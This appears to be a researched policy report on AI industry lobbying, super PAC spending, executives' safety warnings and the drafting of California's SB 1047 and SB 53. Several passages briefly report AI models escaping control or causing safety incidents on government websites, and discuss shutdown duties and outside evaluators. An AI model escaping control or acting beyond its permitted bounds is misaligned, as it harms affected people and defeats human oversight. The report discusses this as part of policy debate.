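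The companies answer that they have been warning about AI's dangers for years, and the record supports them. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI was founded. Amodei writes that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because of its warnings. Early warnings don't rule out a selfish motive, because a founder who wants money and staff for a safety-minded lab also benefits from fear. But if fear were a good way to sell AI, other technology companies would presumably use it. Zuckerberg, Huang and Amazon's Jeff Bezos have mostly told the public not to worry, and Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew.

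Resignations are better evidence of sincere fear, because employees give something up by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate that he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in its behaviour and partly "so I could speak more freely". He also exposed exit agreements under which former staff who criticised the company risked losing their equity. OpenAI then dropped those agreements. Jon Benton left Anthropic shortly before Coxon and said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". A company that wanted to use its employees' fears as advertising would have little reason to penalise criticism so heavily.

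If Amodei had been warning mainly to attract buyers for Anthropic's shares, he should have had less reason to continue after they were sold. Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press, and he published his second essay, with its training delay, 11 days later. This timing is only rough evidence of his motives, since executives of a listed company still care about its reputation and share price.

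Kokotajlo said in September that the executives' talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action, the Los Angeles Times reports. In his view, public alarm could have produced binding laws, but the labs' voluntary plans diverted it to an easier alternative. Executives who sincerely fear AI could have that effect without intending it. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, observed that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators and set the terms of the audits, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre.

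Stosz wondered whether evaluators offered "employee-like" access could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI had let METR look into only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death while the staff refuse to discuss the other dinosaur escapes.

He proposed a way to tell a real slowdown from "regulatory capture or safetywashing". If the labs are pacing themselves, measurements of how quickly they are automating AI research should start to bend downwards. He also suggested that they cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. Anthropic's six-week delay looks small by this standard. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous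 capabilities by two or three days. The forecasters are critics of the company, but even a generous reader of Amodei's essays would need to see a delay much longer than six weeks before concluding that the leading labs are pacing themselves.

No one can know what Congress would have done if the executives had kept quiet. Their support may have reduced pressure for a law, as Kokotajlo fears, or made it easier for cautious legislators to support one. The essays brought proposals such as embedded evaluators and speed limits to a much larger audience, and legislators who want to make them compulsory can now quote the head of Anthropic.

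### Washington loses patience

By late October, many lawmakers, aides and other insiders in both parties were tired of hearing AI executives talk about catastrophe and wished they would just build their products safely, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Lawmakers complained that the executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance.

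The politicians who spoke on the record had different grievances. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to persuade the public of AI's value. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said executives like Altman wanted the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, and that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money. Both Democrats objected to the executives' power, so executives saying less in public would probably not satisfy them.

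None of the four called the danger science fiction. Moreno came closest in his letter, but he accused Amodei of causing panic, which a true warning can also do.

Trump administration officials criticized Anthropic because Amodei attended a gathering with the president in late September without mentioning that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. AI companies also said the administration's process for reporting incidents was unclear.

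Anthropic then annoyed people further by circulating a draft safety bill and retreating from parts of it. OpenAI also drew criticism from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who called its policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The Federal Trade Commission was also developing an investigation of both companies.

Anthropic had thus irritated some officials by talking too much about future catastrophes, and others by not disclosing enough about incidents that had already happened. Curi advises AI chief executives to "do less", but if they also disclosed less, officials would learn even less about the next escape.

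## Lobbying, campaign money and the funding of nonprofits

AI companies spend far more on federal lobbying than safety nonprofits do, but election spending is more even. In the 2026 campaign, groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent at least as much on congressional candidates as the industry's main political network. Some of the safety side's money came from Anthropic and lab employees. The money therefore doesn't divide neatly between the industry and its critics, and people have reason to ask how independent the safety groups are.

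### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports of what they spent and which subjects they raised. These are approximate totals for four companies, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
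| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The last column shows sums of quarterly figures from Tech Oversight, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and, for Meta's third quarter, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

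The older figures are less reliable. The pre-2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic and the 2023 figure for Meta come from PowerMap (2026), a website that mistakenly lists Meta's 2025 total under 2024. However, PowerMap's 2024 figure for OpenAI is consistent with the growth that Issue One reports. Meta's 2024 figure and Nvidia's 2023 figure are calculated from Issue One's totals.

Even recent counts of lobbying spending differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts on their filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. All three companies spent a record amount on lobbying that quarter.

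The nonprofits spend far less. The Center for AI Policy reported $74,165 for one quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, about as much as Meta spent each day that year. Its filings total $531,720. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 for Encode across three filings, about as much as Anthropic spent every four days in the summer of 2026. A small budget has more effect in a state capital. Encode and another safety group spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in about ten weeks, which the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* calls a considerable sum for a state.

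These filings understate what both sides do, because open letters, research, public campaigns and company advertisements don't count as lobbying. But the gap between them is so large that better accounting would probably not close it.

The company totals also cover much lobbying unrelated to loss of control. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists a child-safety bill, export controls on chips and the cost of electricity for data centres. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company can list a subject without revealing which side it took.

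Counts of lobbyists are even rougher. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That method counts anyone who mentions AI, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) found AI in the disclosures of Coca-Cola and several sports leagues. The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, looked for lobbying on preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Nearly all the filings from before mid-2025 were about financial institutions.

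Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That isn't right, because some of the companies favour more oversight, as the same article notes. Anthropic, which publicly supports audits, outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. An advocate may consider Anthropic's proposals too weak, but they are still proposals for regulation.

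It is also hard to tell what the spending achieved. Issue One writes that the industry's 2025 lobbying "paid off", citing President Trump's December order against state AI laws as an example, but Trump wanted to beat China in AI and might have signed it anyway. Sometimes a company lobbies more because it is already in trouble. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose to a record early in 2026, while the company was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Its spending set another record in the spring, but in June the Commerce Department still imposed export controls that took its models offline.

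### The super PAC networks

Lobbyists try to persuade officials who are already in office, while super PACs try to influence who gets elected. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It has to name its donors, but these can include nonprofits that don't name their own.

The main industry network is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The network wants rapid development, light regulation and one national standard instead of differing state laws. It spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. By April 2026 the network said it had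 raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An offshoot, Build American AI, advertises on issues rather than candidates.

Its main opponent is Public First, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. The group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic and said in June that it had raised $80 million, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports. The nonprofit funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and one also called Public First for both.

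Anthropic is Public First Action's only publicly known donor. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the group's secrecy about its other donors, and the criticism carries some weight because the newsletter is sympathetic to the safety side. The article also reports that Anthropic barred the use of its $20 million gift to influence federal elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if the gift pays for staff and issue advertising, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

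Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, started in June 2026 with the stated aim of countering groups like Leading the Future. It had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

CNBC added up what these networks had spent on federal candidates by 20 October. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays the figures:

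| Side | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups wanting stronger safeguards | $32.1M | $6.9M | $39.0M |
| Leading the Future network | about $26M | about $8M | about $34M |

The two totals add up to $73 million, but CNBC's overall figure was $78.5 million. The $5.5 million difference is slightly larger than the safety side's lead, so that lead is uncertain.

Other tallies differ because they count different things. Curi puts the safety side at $48 million by including individual donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups. That figure covers money given rather than spent. It also counts Anthropic as part of the industry, which is reasonable for a group worried about corporate money in general but puts Public First's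 best-known donor in the same category as Leading the Future's donors.

Backers of Leading the Future also gave heavily elsewhere. The Politico article *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Taxes, cryptocurrency or party loyalty presumably motivated some of these donations, but the records don't give donors' reasons.

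By October, Leading the Future was struggling. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. The network still had more than $20 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The network had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

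### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, was running for an open seat in Congress. Think Big spent $8.3 million against him. Its allies said in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

The amount spent supporting Bores is uncertain. UA.News reports that Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him. But WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report published the day before the vote, gives just over $15 million as the total for both sides. UA.News may have mistaken the combined figure for one side's spending.

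Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, a margin small enough that $8.3 million of hostile advertising could have made the difference. It is equally possible that the advertising helped Bores, since NPR's reporters thought its main effect had been to make him better known in a crowded field. There is no way to know how the primary would have gone without the money, and Manhattan voters had many other reasons to choose one Democrat over the other.

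Leading the Future's victory had little effect on policy. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The network had also come to support the final version of the New York law after the governor got legislators to weaken it, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It still kept opposing a legislator who had backed the stronger version. Its continued opposition makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as a way to change one state's law.

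Such warnings could work without appearing in spending records, because a super PAC doesn't need to spend money against a candidate who keeps quiet about AI for fear of it. After 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had a reputation for intimidating candidates in this way, although Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that the evidence it swung any elections is weak. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates open to AI regulation because of this kind of intimidation.

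In this case the threat seems to have backfired, at least by the autumn. Donors gave to the safety side because they feared the threat, and after September dozens of members of Congress were publicly calling for action on AI. There is no record of how many candidates had kept quiet earlier in the year.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and safety advocates quickly took credit. Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, called siding with the tech industry an "absolute catastrophe". Bores said allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

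The two biggest AI political networks mostly stayed out of the general election. Both had backed primary winners who went on to win in November, but Leading the Future spent its general-election money largely on safe seats. Victories by candidates who would have won anyway are weak evidence of either network's influence.

The clearest defeat for industry money was in South Carolina. Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million in the final weeks to help Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, but she lost. Carson said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". However, her seat already looked at risk when the super PAC began spending. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Democrats were winning that night in several places where they usually lose, so Graham might have lost regardless of what she or her supporters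 thought about AI.

Voters who turned against the industry were often angry about data centres. In Texas and Ohio, the Democrats who won races for governor and senator campaigned on unease about them. Most local ballot measures to restrict data centres passed, including 21 in Ohio. The measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation.

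A voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills without having heard of loss of control of AI. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. A senator elected on that issue has a mandate to deal with data centres, but not necessarily to require audits of AI models.

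Exit polls asked about AI and data centres together. According to Cato, 55% of Ohio voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as did 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Those voters were also more likely to favour the Democrat. But in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in October, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue. Both results can be true, because a voter can call several issues major and still vote mostly on the cost of living. Some Democrats may also have called AI a major factor because their party was campaigning on it, in which case their answer reflected party loyalty more than AI's effect on their vote.

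A better test would check whether the swing was larger in districts where the Democrat campaigned on AI than in similar districts where the Democrat didn't. Even that wouldn't distinguish fear of AI from dislike of data centres.

### How independent the nonprofits are

Critics who call the safety movement a front for the labs usually point to Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. Curi says the philanthropy has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the philanthropy when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune the philanthropy distributes, invested early in Anthropic.

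A funder with friends and money at Anthropic has a conflict of interest, since it might prefer groups that go easy on the company. But the conflict isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. Several safety groups ask for things that would badly hurt Anthropic, including a ban on superintelligence, which would end its main project.

If the funder does influence nonprofits, it probably does so by choosing which ones to fund. A foundation rarely needs to tell a nonprofit what to say when it can pick one that already agrees. Outsiders could look for this by comparing successful applications with rejected ones, but foundations don't normally publish the rejections. A nonprofit's list of donors at least shows readers where to look for bias.

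In the best-known case of such funding, Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some of the fellows worked on AI policy while senators were considering licences for advanced models. Critics feared that the fellows would push Congress to focus on extinction risk and to adopt rules that suited the leading labs.

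The arrangement has a good defence. Scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows for decades, and the aides Akash Wasil met in 2023 badly wanted someone to explain AI to them. Fellows also answer to the office, which can ignore their advice. But an office with only one person who understands AI is poorly placed to notice what that person leaves out, and Open Philanthropy, which had firm views on AI, had helped decide who was available. It could have lessened this worry by paying into a common pool and letting a body with no position on AI choose the fellows.

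Lab employees have become donors themselves. Curi names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI among those who gave to the safety side in 2026. An OpenAI employee who gives to that side is opposing a super PAC that the company's president helped fund, so the gift is hard to see as a favour to the employer. An Anthropic employee's gift is more ambiguous, because Public First supports the kind of rules that Anthropic says it wants. Employees of both companies may own shares whose value depends on those rules.

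### Regulatory capture

When Neil Chilson compared the AI companies with AT&T, he was accusing them of regulatory capture. Testing that accusation requires a stricter definition than "rules that companies like". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that is consistently directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action.

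Ordinary lobbying meets at most part of that definition. A company that lobbies may fail to influence a rule, or it may win one that also serves the public, as when a careful manufacturer asks for safety standards that its careless rivals would have to meet. To establish capture, a critic has to identify a rule or a pattern of enforcement, explain how it harms the public, and trace it to the industry. Lobbying totals and campaign donations can help with the tracing, but not with judging whether the rule is bad.

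Chilson is roughly right that AT&T had a long monopoly after 1913, since it dominated American telephone service until its break-up in 1984. Its president, Theodore Vail, had also argued publicly for regulation instead of competition. But AT&T accepted the 1913 settlement under antitrust pressure, promising to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines and to limit its purchases of competitors. Rules friendlier to AT&T came in 1921, when Congress made telephone mergers easier.

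AT&T also owned wires that its competitors needed, and many officials believed that one network would be cheaper than several. AI has no equivalent of those wires. Several labs compete at the frontier, and anyone can download capable models. A law requiring every lab to test its models would not give any one lab a monopoly, although the smallest lab covered would find the cost hardest to bear.

Mark MacCarthy, who disputed the comparison in The National, judges proposals by what they require. He wants the government to require testing for cyberattacks, weapons development and dangerous unintended actions before and after release, and companies to be liable for harm their models cause. He is much less keen on "blanket mandates" and vague, non-binding agreements to slow down, which he thinks might do more harm than good. On this view, Anthropic could be right to ask for testing but wrong to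 ask for a coordinated slowdown, whatever its motives.

Capture can also mean too little regulation, and experts worried more about that in 2024. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, published that year. The specialists were mainly concerned that the industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence:

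| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' regard for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Seventeen interviews can show which methods specialists suspect, but not how well any of them works. The specialists were also interviewed before the super PACs existed and before lab executives called for a slowdown. Still, spending reports mostly miss the channel they mentioned most often, agenda-setting. An executive can influence the agenda at little expense beyond travel by persuading a senator that biological weapons are the urgent problem, as Dario Amodei may have done in July 2023.

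Leading the Future's campaign comes closest to what the specialists feared. Hashim and Irwin report that it backed preemption of state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which would have left the companies with fewer rules to follow. That is an attempt at capture if one thinks the state laws serve the public. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state laws, so far without success. Public First does not wholly oppose preemption. Carson told CNBC that it would be natural for Congress to pass a comprehensive federal approach.

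In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protections for companies that share information with competitors, according to Infobae. This lobbying has attracted less attention than the other items, though it most resembles the AT&T story. Labs might need such protections to warn one another about an escaped model or to agree on a slower pace of development. The protections could also cover a cartel if Congress wrote them broadly enough to include prices or the timing of commercial releases.

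## How state AI safety bills were drafted and changed

Successive drafts of a bill sometimes show what a company got for its money, which spending records rarely do. State legislatures publish each version, and companies that want changes often request them in signed letters, so anyone can compare the requests with the results. From 2024 to 2026, legislators in three states passed four AI safety bills. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, and the three that became law all require less of AI companies than SB 1047 would have.

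### What SB 1047 first required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) lists three nonprofit co-sponsors: Encode (then called Encode Justice); the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group that published the extinction statement; and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. Their sponsorship shows that they backed the bill early and had access to Wiener, but it doesn't show who wrote which clause.

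The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or of similar ability. No existing model was that large. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" three main dangers: that the model could help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, that it could help someone do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks, or that it could do as much damage by committing crimes on its own. A developer that couldn't exclude them had to:

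- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled
- write a safety plan, follow it, and file it with a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division
- certify each year that it was complying, with perjury charges possible for a false statement
- refrain from training the model at all if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, "or the covered model itself", could use it to cause such harm.

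Developers also had 72 hours to report safety incidents. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could order the developer to delete the model after harm or an imminent threat.

The phrase "or the covered model itself" made the bill cover loss of control, but the findings that explain why California needed the law list only weapons and cyberattacks as specific threats.

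LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047, several of which came before the summer's loudest objections. The April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced the safety decision before training with a "limited duty exemption" for models that a developer could show were harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this was still impossible because nobody can test a model before it exists. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the complaint and removed the exemption. The chamber can't have wanted this, since every developer of a covered model now had to follow the rules. The committee also required outside audits from 2028 and, in response to another chamber complaint, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

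This committee report is the best evidence of why the bill changed, because the staff gave their reasons for each change as they proposed it. It also shows that the advocates' argument had reached the staff, who reprinted the 2023 extinction statement and wrote in their own summary that the amended bill was a strong framework for oversight in the face of possible human extinction.

### The objection that the danger was hypothetical

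The Senate had passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer, much of it repeating the charge that the danger was imaginary. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade group NetChoice, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had caused mass casualties with such a model. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, thought the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, according to a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats.

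In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said, "It almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this." He was surprised that legislators had written one, and he wanted a narrower bill about near-term harm. A later newsletter, From the New World's *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, more harshly dismissed the advocates' ideas as "fantasies" older than modern AI.

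NetChoice was right that AI models had caused no casualties by 2024, but this was weak evidence against a bill covering models that didn't exist yet. Lofgren's complaint about neglected harms was also weaker than it sounded, because California legislators were considering about 50 AI bills that year, some of which addressed those harms. Her argument about timing was better, because the bill relied on tests and standards that scientists had barely begun to develop. In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Meta executive Rob Sherman made much the same point when he objected to a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

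Meta, which also gives away models for others to modify, argued that the bill placed unrealistic duties on companies that do this. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would "cripple" academic research, which depends on such models. This objection had more substance than the charge that the risks were fantasy, because a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule that held the company responsible for later misuse would discourage it from releasing the model.

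The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, criticized its supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that when he was shown a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, he wrote "EA just doing EA things". The bill's registered supporters do include many AI safety groups, but they also include California's service employees' union and the Latino Community Foundation.

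OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August in a letter signed by Jason Kwon, who defended the company's subpoenas to nonprofits a year later. He argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, that differing state laws would slow the country down, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since Kwon objected to which government would enforce the rules. Wiener also told the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the days of floppy disks.

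Events have supported Wiener on this point. In August 2026 Mother Jones reported that neither of the leading federal AI safety bills had reached a committee vote. A company that opposed state rules in favour of federal ones had faced no federal AI safety law for two years.

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) defended the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it contained no licensing.

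### What Anthropic asked for and got

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to require each developer to have a safety plan but let the developer decide its contents. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer had no plan, ignored its plan, or made false statements about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would make the developer more likely to be liable.

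Legislators amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who then worked for another of the co-sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Compared with Anthropic's requests, they fall into three groups:

- **Adopted.** Legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division, deleted the perjury clause and a rule on uniform pricing, and made developers publish their plans. They told courts to consider the quality of a plan when judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying an existing model.
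- **Partly adopted.** Penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene earlier. The bill no longer named deletion as a remedy. Developers had to specify their tests before releasing a model, rather than before training it.
- **Refused.** Cloud companies still had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, and the limit stayed at 72 hours. Protection for employees who report dangers stayed broader than the company wanted.

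Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). His statement leaves little doubt that industry objections led to the changes, but Anthropic's own share is harder to determine. The Chamber of Commerce had also objected to criminal liability, and Calvin writes that startups as well as larger companies complained about the pricing rule. Anthropic's influence is easier to trace in a more unusual request. It had suggested that the existing Government Operations Agency take over the job of deciding which models were large enough to cover, and the amended bill gave the agency that job.

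The agency also got powers that Anthropic had not asked for, including the power to set binding rules for auditors. Auditors who knowingly misreported could face penalties. The first version of the bill would have sent safety plans to a state office. The August version published them with some redactions, so journalists and rival researchers could read them, which was the most useful change for outsiders. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the move to publication but still opposed the bill.

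The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the new text was "halfway" between its own version and the original, and that the benefits "likely" outweighed the costs. It had promised support only if all its requested changes were made, and it did not ask him to sign the bill. Meta declined to discuss the amendments, and OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill six days after the amendments were made. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute called the changes "more about optics than substance" and said they appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

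Wald was too dismissive, because the change to penalties was substantial. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which supports AI regulation, confirms that a developer who broke the rules would pay nothing unless harm or an imminent threat followed. A fine after a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, or everyone, is a poor substitute for enforcement beforehand. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might enforce the wrong ones. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on how likely it is that people could recover from the first catastrophe.

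### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the final Senate vote was 29–9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Eight more senators voted against this milder bill than had voted against the stricter version in May, probably because opponents had spent the summer organising.

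Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gives three main reasons:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove as dangerous.
2. It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
3. Rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

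Governor Gavin Newsom disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

His first reason is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. A governor worried about small models should want a broader law, yet this one applies its main duties only to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The expert advice he received in between may have changed his mind. The cost to the industry may also have mattered more to him than the veto message suggests. Neither the message nor the fact that the companies had lobbied him is enough to settle this, since a governor may agree with a lobbyist for his own reasons.

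### SB 53 and the governor's experts

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom announced he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules. Two of their leaders were Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, according to the website California Compute. The third was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

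The final report of the governor's expert group, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener already had a modest bill, SB 53, covering whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and credited the group. The order of events fits his account, so the group's influence on SB 53 is about as well established as Anthropic's influence on the August amendments.

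Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill as well, this time with the Secure AI Project, another nonprofit. They kept SB 1047's safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and computing centre. They dropped liability for catastrophes, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the rules for cloud companies. The maximum penalty fell from a share of a model's cost, potentially tens of millions of dollars, to $1 million per violation.

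In early September 2025, legislators also deleted SB 53's requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. Its August 2024 letter had listed outside auditors among the good ways to regulate a fast-moving field, which is a reason to doubt that it demanded the deletion. Other companies had more reason to object, and the published texts don't include the names of those who did.

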